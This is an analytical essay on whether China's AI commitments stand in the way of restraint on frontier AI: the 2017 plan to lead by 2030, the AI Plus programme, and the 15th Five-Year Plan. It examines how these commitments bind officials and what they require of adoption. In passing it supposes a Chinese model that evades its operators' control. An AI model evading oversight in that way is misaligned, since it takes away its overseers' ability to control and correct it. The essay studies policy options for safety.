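# How far China's AI development commitments stand in the way of restraint

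## What restraint would mean and how Chinese plans bind

China's government intends to lead the world in artificial intelligence by 2030, an aim it set out in a 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet. It also intends to spread the technology through the whole economy under AI Plus, a State Council programme from August 2025. Local governments subsidise much of the computing power that AI firms rent.

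These commitments matter abroad because many arguments about slowing AI down depend on what China does. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports an argument common in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, China won't, and so America can't. Thompson adds that people who make this argument tend to begin by admitting that they aren't experts on China.

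If China's leaders came to believe that a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) was dangerous, what in their own plans would stop them from acting?

As far as outsiders can tell, the leaders do not believe this now. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable (CNA, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). On a visit to Washington in September 2026, the Party leader Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, but neither government agreed to slow anything down (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Opinion is moving, though, and in November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could come to threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*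 (Zhuang, 2026) found that Chinese technologists and policy advisers were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, and that some influential advisers were privately interested in the idea. So a change of mind at the top is at least conceivable.

### Four steps of restraint

Restraint means a deliberate limit on frontier AI for safety reasons. It can take four forms, each more drastic than the one before:

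1. Testing before release. A laboratory has to show a regulator, before launch, that its model will not help a user make a biological weapon or break into a power grid.
2. Delayed or limited release. The laboratory finishes the model but holds it back for some months, or offers it only to vetted customers.
3. Conditions on large training runs. A laboratory that wants to use more than a set amount of computing power needs a licence first, and inspectors may watch the run.
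4. A halt to frontier training. Laboratories stop training anything more capable than today's models, as an open letter asked them to do for six months in 2023.

China already has some of the means to test AI models and limit their release, although it developed them for other purposes. Companies file generative AI services with the internet regulator, which received 238 filings in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). The regulator's auditors concentrated on how models answer politically sensitive questions. The authorities also made technology companies switch off AI functions across the country during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating, according to Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*. Given these purposes, neither measure counts as restraint. Both also applied to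 finished products, so they tell us little about whether Beijing would interfere with the training of a new model.

Restraint would require China's leaders to give something up on the basis of a forecast, while the model in question is still useful and making money. Earlier promises about growth and technological leadership would constrain them most at that point. A common view in Beijing is that none of this needs working out in advance, because the state could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting the people responsible, as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) puts it. Perhaps it could, but that would be an emergency response to harm that had already started.

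### Three channels of lock-in

Lock-in is the degree to which an earlier commitment makes restraint harder for the leadership. This can happen in three ways. First, a plan may require something that restraint would prevent. Second, if officials win promotion by delivering AI projects, they have reason to resist or weaken an order to stop. Third, governments and firms have already built facilities such as data centres, which cost money whether or not anyone trains a model in them.

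For each commitment, the sections below address what the text requires, what officials gain by carrying it out, and what governments and firms have already built because of it.

The answers will depend on the form of restraint. A month of testing would delay a product launch but leave every data centre running, so even strong lock-in might not prevent the testing. A halt to frontier training would affect all three channels at once.

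### Who decides

Final authority lies with the Party centre, meaning the Central Committee and, in practice, the small group of top leaders around Xi. The State Council turns the Party's decisions into government policy. Five bodies beneath them matter most for AI:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, drafts the national five-year plan, checks provincial plans against it and coordinates AI Plus.
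- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates industry, including electronics, telecoms and software.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) funds and organises research, and took the lead in carrying out the 2017 plan.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls online content and runs the filing system for AI services.
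- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles intelligence and counter-intelligence.

Singer and Sheehan trace how influence among these agencies shifted from MOST in 2017 to the CAC in the early 2020s, and how the NDRC's influence grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They rely partly on the order in which agencies sign a regulation, which in China roughly indicates rank. The CAC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI first and the NDRC second, ahead of five other agencies.

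### How a central text becomes a local task

Four kinds of document come up again and again, and they differ in who issues them and how hard they are to change.

China's most authoritative planning document is the outline of the five-year plan for the economy and society. The 15th plan covers 2026 to 2030. The Communist Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the outline, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves it. Lawmakers wrote this sequence into the National Development Planning Law on 12 March 2026, the day they approved the 15th plan, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026).

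A plan for a single field, such as the 2017 plan for AI, can come from the State Council alone. So can "opinions" (意见), which are firmer than the English word suggests, because a higher body uses them to instruct lower ones. The State Council's AI Plus opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), were addressed to every province and ministry, put the NDRC in charge of coordination and required each recipient to adapt the work to local conditions. Provinces and cities then respond with action plans, which are often more specific than the document that prompted them. Liaoning, in the north-east, responded to the AI Plus slogan before the State Council had issued its opinions, aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

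The central government deliberately keeps its plans loose. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an approach that Chinese leaders think has worked before, notably in the internet boom of the 2010s. The central government signals what it wants, local governments and private investors fill in the rest, and many projects fail while some succeed.

The five-year outline is implemented through a more formal process. The adopted law, which Wei (2026) sets beside its three drafts in *Law on National Development Plans*, lays out the steps. The planning department, the NDRC, prepares opinions on implementation, and each ministry and region works out its own tasks from them. The State Council's annual plan divides the main indicators into yearly targets. Provinces send their draft outlines to the NDRC so that it can align them with the national one, and cities and counties align theirs with the level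 above. Progress is an "important reference" in judging the performance of each region and ministry.

The law's scope may matter more for restraint than its procedures, because the law applies only to the five-year outline. It doesn't cover the 2017 plan or the AI Plus opinions, so the State Council, with the Party's consent, could replace either with a new document without going to the legislature. The slower procedure would apply only where the five-year outline repeats the aims of the plan or the opinions.

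### Binding and indicative targets

Planners label each headline target in the outline as either binding or indicative. The government must meet binding targets, while indicative targets only state what planners expect to happen. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, lists 20 indicators, eight of them binding, and its table uses "anticipatory" for "indicative". The binding indicators cover years of schooling, five climate and environmental measures, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. Growth in GDP, research spending and the digital economy's share of output are all indicative, and no indicator measures AI by itself.

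China's planners divide responsibility among particular bodies for meeting binding indicators and for tasks in public services, environmental protection and security. They promise only to create favourable conditions for meeting indicative indicators and for industrial development generally, which includes building up an AI industry.

Binding targets have also become less common. Hofman (2026), in *Deciphering the 15th Five Year Plan*, counts 33 indicators in the 13th plan, almost 60 per cent of them binding, against 21 in the current one and under 40 per cent. (Hofman counts one two-part indicator twice, hence 21 and not 20.)

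Officials can have strong reasons to meet even an "indicative" target. Hofman also writes that the plan's indicators help shape the performance measures on which officials' promotion depends. An official who wants promotion may therefore pursue an indicative target as hard as a binding one. The label establishes what the text requires but not how officials respond, and growth targets are the obvious place to look for evidence of that.

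### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (protection from accident) and security (protection from deliberate harm), which complicates the search for signs of restraint in Chinese documents. The English translator of the State Council opinions chose between "safety", "security" and "safety and security" case by case.

In AI policy, the word has an even broader meaning. Singer and Sheehan write that "AI safety" in China largely meant content control until late 2022. Since then, a growing number of senior academics, some of them close to government, have used it to include catastrophic risks such as loss of human control. An official who promises more *anquan* could therefore be thinking of censorship, hacking, a factory accident or a model its operators can no longer control, and readers can only tell which from the context.

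The word also appears in a standard formula, "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), which lawmakers put into Article 3 of the planning law. The five-year outline includes a version, with a promise to "consolidate security in the course of development" and to pursue development in a secure environment. The formula does not rank the two. Hofman notes that Xi has argued that each is the basis of the other. During the regulatory loosening of 2023, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan invoked a version popular in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Leaders who came to fear a model could cite the same formula to justify restraint.

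### Why a plan's text cannot bind its authors

A plan cannot do much to bind leaders who can rewrite it. Articles 20 and 21 of the planning law allow changes to the five-year outline only through a legal procedure, but the leaders carry out that procedure themselves. After an evaluation, the State Council proposes a change, the Party centre agrees, and the legislature's Standing Committee approves it, with no opposition party or independent court to block it.

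Even binding targets can be dropped. The 15th plan dropped a binding goal for energy intensity and gave more prominence to one for carbon intensity, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. That change came with a new plan, so it is weaker evidence about what leaders would do partway through a plan.

This kind of freedom favours restraint up to a point, because leaders can drop a growth target to make room for a safety limit. But they could drop the limit just as easily, and foreign governments would know it. Economists usually treat such freedom as a handicap, because lenders and investors have trouble believing the promises of a ruler who can break any of them.

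Some Chinese lawyers would give the text more weight. Zhou Guangquan, a senior member of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, argues that the planning law turns the Party's proposals into the binding will of the state. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), which reports Zhou's view, agrees that the law matters but sees it as constraining local governments and ministries, whose discretion to adjust plans moves up to the centre. Even for them, the penalties for unauthorised changes remain vague.

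This does create one obstacle, which could well stop a cautious regulator but could not stop Xi. If officials at the CAC wanted to put conditions on large training runs without instruction from above, Article 26 would oblige them to keep their policy in line with the industrial direction of the national plan. They might also have to get past the reviews that Singer and Sheehan describe, in which the government assesses how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence.

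If these commitments constrain the top leaders themselves, the constraint must come from something other than the wording. It could come from subordinates, because leaders act through thousands of officials, and a new sentence in a plan does not by itself change what those officials have spent their careers learning to deliver.

The Party also relies on economic growth for its claim to rule. It holds no competitive national elections, so it justifies its position largely through rising living standards. In late 2022, with growth down to about 3 per cent and people protesting against pandemic lockdowns, the leadership turned towards looser regulation of AI, which Singer and Sheehan attribute partly to economic need. It is hard to isolate the effect of the weak economy, because ChatGPT appeared in the same months and showed that China had fallen behind the United States.

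Money already spent also makes restraint harder. Leaders can withdraw a target quickly, but a city that borrowed to build a computing centre will still owe the money and want customers for the centre.

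## The 2017 plan to lead the world by 2030

The oldest of the commitments is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) published an English translation of the whole text, *Full Translation*, twelve days later. The plan sets three deadlines and describes how good Chinese AI should be, how big the industry should be and what rules should exist by each one.

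| Deadline | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First AI laws; a capability for security assessment and control |
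| 2030 | World-leading theory, technology and applications; the world's "primary" AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

The plan's industry targets looked steep at the time. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry that year, about a tenth of the plan's 2020 target. But the plan doesn't define "core" or "related", and it doesn't label any target as binding or indicative.

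Those six sums are the only numbers in the plan's strategic objectives. The promise of leadership has no number attached, and its wording is looser in Chinese than in English. "The world's primary AI innovation center" translates 世界主要人工智能创新中心, from the State Council of China's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). The word 主要 can mean "primary" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world centre" is also a fair reading. The government's own English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses only "a global innovation center". The English translation also omits the qualifier "overall" (总体) from the goal that AI should reach world-leading levels.

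The plan's research tasks include theories of general artificial intelligence and systems combining human and machine intelligence whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level. It gives no dates for these, and they appear in a long list that also covers smart fisheries and parcel sorting.

### What the plan says about safety

Early on, the 2017 plan tells officials to take safety risks seriously while developing AI vigorously, and to strengthen prevention and "guidance on restraint". The English phrase is misleading. The Chinese term, 约束引导, means something like "constraining and steering", and nothing around it suggests limiting the capability of models.

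The plan's supervision clause calls for oversight of the whole process, from algorithm design through product development to use, and would hold designers accountable as well as supervising applications. China's filing system for generative AI, by contrast, deals with finished services. An official who wanted conditions on large training runs could cite the supervision clause as authority, since it covers work done long before release.

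The plan focused on other dangers, though. It asked regulators to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also called for early safety rules on driverless cars and service robots so that these technologies could spread quickly. Its closest reference to loss of control was a call for international research on "robot alienation" (机器人异化), which seems to mean machines turning against the people they serve.

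In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), two of the translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, thought the plan's attention to law and ethics was unusually foresighted for its time. That seems right. Still, the plan set no measure of success for its 2025 promise of a capability for "security assessment and control". The promise is also ambiguous, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "security" and "safety" and could refer to hacking as easily as to dangerous models. Officials can report the local AI industry's growth as a percentage, but the plan gives them no comparable way to report that AI has become more controllable.

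### An office, a blueprint and an adjustment clause

The plan gave overall coordination to a Party-state committee, the leading small group on science and technology reform. It assigned day-to-day work to a new office inside the science ministry (MOST) and the study of longer-term questions to an advisory committee. Officials were to break the plan into tasks, name a body responsible for each, set timetables, and evaluate progress every year and at mid-term. The text sets no penalty for missing a target.

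Triolo and Webster describe MOST as a ministry with waning influence that used AI to stay relevant, linking AI to nearly every other science programme it ran. That gave MOST more to lose than any other agency if the plan failed. Singer and Sheehan's account of the agencies shows that MOST's influence over AI has since declined, so the agency most likely to defend the plan within the government is weaker than it was.

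The plan's final chapter tells officials to carry a single blueprint through to the end (一张蓝图干到底), a stock phrase against changing course whenever the leadership changes. But it also tells them to strengthen "dynamic adjustment" of the plan and its projects, based on progress on tasks, completion of interim goals, and new trends in technology. This list ends with "etc." (等), so other grounds are possible.

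If a Chinese laboratory trained a model that helped users make weapons or evaded its operators' control, the State Council could call that a new trend in technology under the clause and slow AI development without abandoning the plan. It could also use the clause to speed up development after an American breakthrough. The clause does not name any body that must approve a change.

### How ministries and provinces took it up

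MIIT, the industry ministry, followed in December 2017 with an action plan for 2018 to 2020. It was far more exact than its parent. Triolo and Kania (2018), in *Translation*, give its targets for 2020, among them:

- facial recognition that identifies people correctly more than 90 per cent of the time in complex, moving scenes
- 96 per cent average accuracy in recognising spoken Chinese
- 85 per cent accuracy in translating between Chinese and English
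- a chip for AI computing in data centres that performs 128 trillion operations a second
- smart televisions with more than 90 per cent of the television market.

A line on safety mentioned an initial framework for "security assurance" but gave no figure. The targets covered particular products and components, and they expired at the end of 2020. They reflect how an industrial planner saw AI before ChatGPT, as a set of separate devices and services, each with its own accuracy score.

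Provinces and cities copied the national plan's form as well as its aims. Zhejiang Provincial Government's *浙江省新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), which has the same title as the national plan, came out on 4 December and says in its first line that it implements the State Council's document. Anhui's version set targets of 15 billion yuan for the core industry by 2020 and another 100 billion for associated sectors, according to China Banking News. Both figures are exactly a tenth of the national targets.

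By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had followed the national plan with AI policies of their own, and local targets for 2020 added up to 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national goal, according to the British innovation foundation Nesta. Some of this was for show. Tianjin, for example, announced an AI fund of about 15 billion dollars, which foreign analysts compared with American research budgets, but Nesta cites a later review which found that the announcement did not amount to actual spending.

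Local officials responded this way because the plan lets them choose what to build. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) compares it to a wish list. In English, the plan's strategic objectives take up 530 words and its list of tasks 6,704, so a mayor with little interest in leading the world can still find a useful project. One development zone in Nanjing set up an AI venture fund of 8 billion yuan and offered research subsidies of 5 million yuan to each firm that moved in. Oxford Analytica likewise read the national plans as vague about priorities and money but clear that Beijing would reward local AI initiatives.

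*Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024) compares the national plan with the provincial policies that cite it. It finds that local governments put their own economies first and did not share the central government's security ambitions for AI. This matters for restraint because a provincial government that cares about factories and tax revenue has no particular reason to care whether China's best model is the best in the world.

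A good deal of what followed the 2017 plan would probably have happened without it. Hangzhou and Hefei already had AI policies, and China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, as *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out.

### The trillion-yuan goal, five years early

On 2 December 2026 an MIIT official said that China's core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, or about 179 billion dollars, and that the country had more than 6,600 AI firms (Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)). The industry minister had given the same figure in March as the total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By the official count, the industry in 2025 was three times its target size for that year and passed the 2030 target of 1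 trillion yuan five years early.

The minister's figure is uncertain. A second institute under the same ministry puts "core" AI revenue for 2025 at 4.77 trillion yuan, four times as much (Ma, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, 2026). Local totals are just as hard to reconcile with the national one. Shanghai estimates its own AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan in 2025, almost half the minister's national total (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025*, 2026). CAICT, an MIIT research academy, has only recently led the drafting of standards to define the AI sector and decide which companies belong in it (China Daily, *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25*, 2026).

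Still, no official now has to meet the 1 trillion yuan target, so it no longer gives anyone in Beijing a reason to resist a safety limit, if it ever did.

The plan's headline number depends very little on making frontier models. According to CAICT, applications made up 55 per cent of the industry in 2025, infrastructure such as chips and computing 38 per cent, and models and software frameworks 7 per cent, or roughly 84 billion yuan. Without that last segment, the industry would still exceed 1.1 trillion yuan. This calculation leaves out effects on the other segments, since a halt to frontier training would also cut demand for chips and might slow new applications. The models segment is also growing fast, by 189 per cent in a year.

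In March 2026 the head of the NDRC, the planning commission, predicted that AI-related industries would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure as in the 2017 plan (Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026)). In July another NDRC official put "AI-related industries" at just over 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and expected growth of more than 30 per cent in 2026 (People's Daily Online's *中国のAI関連産業、今年の成長率は30％超の見通し* (2026)). From that base, reaching 10 trillion by 2030 would take growth of nearly 60 per cent a year, so the two officials were probably measuring different things. A total as broad as the 10 trillion figure mostly reflects how widely firms use AI, which is the focus of AI Plus.

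### What would count as leading

The remaining promise, to lead the world by 2030, doesn't specify how leadership would be judged. China can already claim to lead on some measures. It holds 60 per cent of the world's AI patents, and its open models have had more than 10 billion downloads, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). The industry minister says that China ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the past year. Neither patents nor downloads show that China's models are the most capable. A developer may choose a Chinese model because it is free and easy to adapt.

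In late 2026, the most capable publicly released AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months. Leading American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be wider.

Hardware is a large part of the problem. The MIIT official who announced the 1.2 trillion also said the ministry would keep pushing for breakthroughs in high-end chips and underlying algorithms, both of which the 2017 plan had listed as weaknesses. Gao Wen, a computer scientist and member of the legislature, said in March that the overall supply of computing power was still insufficient (Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026)). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 15th Five-Year Plan that American export controls have pushed planners to get more out of the chips they have.

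In 2030, Beijing could judge itself by patents, downloads and factories using AI, and declare success without having the best model. Or it could take "world-leading" to mean having the best model, in which case it has about four years to close a gap of some months while short of chips. The plan doesn't rule out the first reading, which would suit leaders who wanted to restrain frontier training.

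Leadership is also relative, so the promise to lead is a much stronger reason against China halting the training of new models alone than against a halt by every country. China would fall further behind each month if it stopped alone, but if every country stopped, it would remain close behind the United States and possibly ahead in applications.

### How much the plan locks in

The plan's text does little to prevent restraint. A month of testing or a delayed release would break none of its promises, and the supervision clause supports conditions on training. Only a years-long halt by China alone would clearly conflict with the plan, and only on the strict reading of leadership. The State Council could then adjust or replace the plan.

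Officials had more at stake in the plan in 2018 than they do now, because local AI projects no longer need it as their justification. For example, the Shijingshan District Science and Technology Commission's *石景山区“十五五”时期人工智能产业发展规划* (2026), a draft AI plan released in July for a district of Beijing, is based on the district's own five-year plan and commits to carrying out AI Plus. Local governments still set targets for the size of the industry. Beijing wants its AI industry to exceed 550 billion yuan this year, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Resistance to a limit on training would probably come from a few rich places whose leaders the central government listens to, since Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong account for more than 80 per cent of China's AI industry.

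The plan left behind parks, funds and special zones. MIIT had named eight national AI innovation zones by February 2021, according to the trade monitor Global Trade Alert. Their tenants and staff would lose from a slump in AI, but most could carry on with existing models if frontier training stopped. Companies and cities were already investing in AI before 2017, so withdrawing the plan would leave most of those interests in place.

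## AI Plus and whether adoption targets need frontier models

The AI Plus opinions of 26 August 2025 have largely replaced the 2017 plan as local officials' justification for AI projects. Their numerical targets concern diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, households and government. The leadership could limit frontier training and still meet these targets if the models China already has are good enough, but restraint would be much harder if the targets depend on better models every year.

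### What the State Council asked for

The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. Within them the State Council asks for everything from farm drones and virtual teachers to AI in bidding for public contracts. It sets three dates:

- By 2027, China should have integrated AI broadly and deeply with the six fields, and the adoption rate of new smart devices and agents should exceed 70 per cent.
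- By 2030, the adoption rate should exceed 90 per cent, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth.
- By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society.

Smart devices include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. An agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks for its user, such as booking a trip.

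The 70 and 90 per cent figures are the only numerical targets in the document. Seven further clauses describe the support AI will need, with no figures or deadlines. In them, the State Council asks officials to back new model designs and more efficient training, speed up work on AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, encourage open-source models and attract long-term investors. If the document covers frontier AI at all, it does so in these clauses. But the State Council set no target for making Chinese models more capable, so officials who do nothing towards that don't miss one.

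The safety clause, which comes last, lists the risks of opaque models, hallucinations (confident false answers) and algorithmic bias. It calls for monitoring, early warning, emergency response and "categorized and graded management", meaning stricter rules where the risk is higher. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), a five-year AI plan for a city of more than 30 million people, includes a local version that would strictly control entry to high-risk settings and treat low-risk ones leniently. Under that approach, the grade depends on where someone uses a model, so a very capable model doing routine office work could face light rules.

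The NDRC coordinates the programme, and the document, like the 2017 plan, contains no penalty for missing targets. Political backing has since grown, and the 15th Five-Year Plan calls for full implementation of AI Plus, as People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) notes.

### How officials count adoption

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, points out that the State Council did not explain what the 70 per cent is a percentage of. It could be a share of people, firms or devices. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* takes it to mean more than 70 per cent of people in China. The Chinese wording is looser than the usual English translation because it covers "smart devices, agents and other applications" (智能终端、智能体等应用), which leaves room to count more applications.

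Officials don't appear to have settled the matter since. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator), the NDRC and MIIT issued joint rules for agents, which define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, according to a translation from Sinocism, a newsletter on China. That clarifies one of the things to count. But the CAC's explanation of the rules, *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), repeats the 70 per cent goal without giving a method for calculating it.

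Local governments have adopted the target anyway. In December 2025 Chongqing turned the opinions of China's State Council into an action plan that committed the city to passing 70 per cent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent in 2027. Seven months later, the city's five-year AI plan showed only a dash for the 2025 adoption rate, leaving the targets without a published baseline. Chongqing had not yet built a system for monitoring its main AI indicators and was waiting for national instructions on how to do so.

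Several official and commercial figures look like progress reports, but they measure different things:

- The NDRC puts the "overall penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026), which doesn't give the industries or define penetration.
- More than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers use AI, an MIIT official said in December (reported in Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026)).
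- Only 10.6 per cent of those manufacturers have used large AI models to change how they do business. Li Shupin, a researcher at an institute under MIIT, gave this figure to the newspaper Economic Daily while discussing new economic guidance from the Party centre and China's State Council.
- More than 700 million people, over half the population, were using generative AI by June 2026 (Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026)).
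- Dedicated AI apps had 499 million monthly users in May 2026, a count by the data firm QuestMobile that leaves out AI built into phones (TechNode (2026)).

If the target refers to people, China is roughly on course to meet it in 2027. China had 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 42.8 per cent of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). The number then grew by about 100 million in six months. Another eighteen months at that pace would take it just past 70 per cent of the population.

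The 2030 target looks harder to meet on the same reading, because only 80.1 per cent of the population used the internet at the end of 2025. Reaching 90 per cent would require about 140 million more people to go online, and a more capable model would do little to get them there.

The user figures are also generous. The agency behind them based its 2025 count on a telephone survey of 30,000 people and included AI search tools, phones and earbuds, according to China Internet Watch's *China’s gen-AI user base doubled in 6 months*. The most common use is asking questions, and many of these people may never have used an agent as the May rules define it.

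The vagueness of the adoption targets leaves as much room for restraint as the vagueness of the promise to lead the world. Officials can still choose a definition of adoption that lets them report success, and the NDRC's figure for key industries is already above 70 per cent.

### How ministries turned the programme into plans

Ministries have written plans of their own for each sector, and these contain targets that someone can actually count. The plan for manufacturing, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), came out in January with the backing of seven other bodies, including the NDRC and the CAC. By 2027 they want:

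- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications in wide use
- 1,000 model firms for others to copy.

Most of the work behind these numbers is ordinary factory improvement. Cameras check products for defects, software predicts when a machine will break down, and chatbots answer customers. MIIT also asks for things closer to the frontier, such as better chips for training models and laboratories for "world models", which learn to predict how physical surroundings will behave. It wants the scale and usefulness of Chinese AI to rank among the highest in the world by 2027, but doesn't say how it would measure either.

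The energy plan, from the National Development and Reform Commission, is broadly similar. It covers uses such as maintaining equipment and replacing people in dangerous coal-mining jobs. MIIT published a plan for software in September 2026, with a first stage ending in 2028 (Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026)). The targets for that stage are AI development platforms at more than 20,000 software firms and 100 flagship agent applications, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

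Of these sectors, software would probably gain the most from frontier models, because a better model can write and check longer programs. A mine operator needs a system that works with its machinery and rarely fails.

### If frontier training stopped today

If the leadership stopped all training of models more capable than today's, firms could still adapt existing models, shrink them to cut running costs, and train small ones for particular jobs. Such a halt would affect the main commitments roughly as follows.

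| Commitment | With today's models |
|---|---|
| Adoption above 70% by 2027 | Within reach |
| Adoption above 90% by 2030 | Within reach on some definitions; if it refers to people, internet access is the main obstacle |
| Manufacturing targets for models, agents, datasets and applications by 2027 | Within reach |
| AI platforms at 20,000 software firms by 2028 | Within reach, though coding tools would improve more slowly |
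| Faster scientific discovery | Partly within reach, through specialised models |
| More capable basic models | Out of reach, apart from gains in efficiency |
| Very large computing clusters | Possible to build, but with much less reason to |
| World-leading AI in manufacturing by 2027 | At risk if China stops alone |
| An intelligent economy and society by 2035 | Too vague to judge |

China could still meet most of its numerical AI commitments under restraint, and its own figures on manufacturing help explain why. About 30 per cent of larger manufacturers use AI, but only about a third of those have used large models to change their business. The rest either use other kinds of AI or use large models only in minor ways. These firms could make much more use of existing AI.

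Existing models can also run agents on consumer devices. In September 2026, Alibaba launched a system that lets phones carry out complex tasks across several apps, and the phone maker OPPO has since agreed to work with Alibaba on personal agents. According to Global Times, the remaining obstacles to large-scale use are fragmented applications, high deployment costs and a shortage of good training data. Frontier research might lower some of those costs, but cheaper copies of current models would too.

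A halt could even help adoption in one respect. China is short of computing power, and chips no longer used to train frontier models could run existing ones for hospitals and factories.

There are two reasons to be less confident. First, nobody knows how reliable agents must be before factories and government offices trust them with important work. If today's models fall short, adoption could stall well before 90 per cent, and better engineering around the models might not make up the difference. Second, if Beijing announced a halt because more capable models were too dangerous to train, a hospital manager might reasonably wonder whether the one already in use was safe, and investors might stop funding AI projects of any kind. The government would have to persuade people that only the next generation of models was dangerous.

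The length of the halt matters too. A two-year halt would barely affect the 2027 targets, but one lasting until 2035 would leave Chinese firms with nine-year-old technology. The leadership would be unlikely to call the result a fully intelligent economy if other countries had kept developing AI.

### Testing, delayed release and limits on training

The milder forms of restraint would do less to the adoption targets, but they would affect different parts of the programme.

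Testing before release is the easiest restraint to reconcile with adoption targets. People would keep using existing models while regulators tested a new one, and a delay of a month or two would hardly affect whether China met a target for 2027 or 2030. The State Council has already asked for better systems to assess what models can do and for improvements to security assessment and filing, and regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to those processes.

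Delaying or limiting the release of models would conflict with AI Plus, which encourages open-source releases and even proposes that universities give students course credit for open-source work. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy and run it, so the laboratory can't restrict it to vetted customers or take it back. As a compromise, laboratories could keep publishing older models and hold back the newest. The older models would be enough for most factories, though Chinese models might lose some of their popularity abroad.

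Conditions on large training runs would barely affect the adoption targets. A licensing rule with a high threshold would apply to a few laboratories and exempt the small industrial models that manufacturers need. It would slow work on stronger models and might leave some large clusters underused.

The government has started to talk about rules that could cover the training of AI models. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC, an arm of China's State Council, promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which presumably includes training, and faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang gave no thresholds. The same announcement promised "regulatory sandboxes", where firms can try out products under supervision, so the law could loosen some rules as well as tighten others.

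### Does Beijing want general AI as well?

The adoption targets may require little frontier AI, but observers disagree about whether China's leaders want it for its own sake.

Many observers say Chinese policy puts application first. MERICS, a German research institute on China, contrasts China's focus on spreading AI through particular industries with the billions the United States is spending on pursuing superintelligence. KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035* likewise describes a near-term shift from technical breakthroughs to practical uses.

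Chinese officials and advisers often describe the policy this way. Days after the programme came out, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the NDRC, called the next one to two years a "critical window" for deploying AI (Xinhua's *China aims for AI application breakthroughs in key sectors* (2025)). In Economic Daily, Li Shupin contrasted an American path that starts from technical breakthroughs with a Chinese one that starts from the needs of industry. If this description is right, the leadership could restrain frontier training without losing much it cares about.

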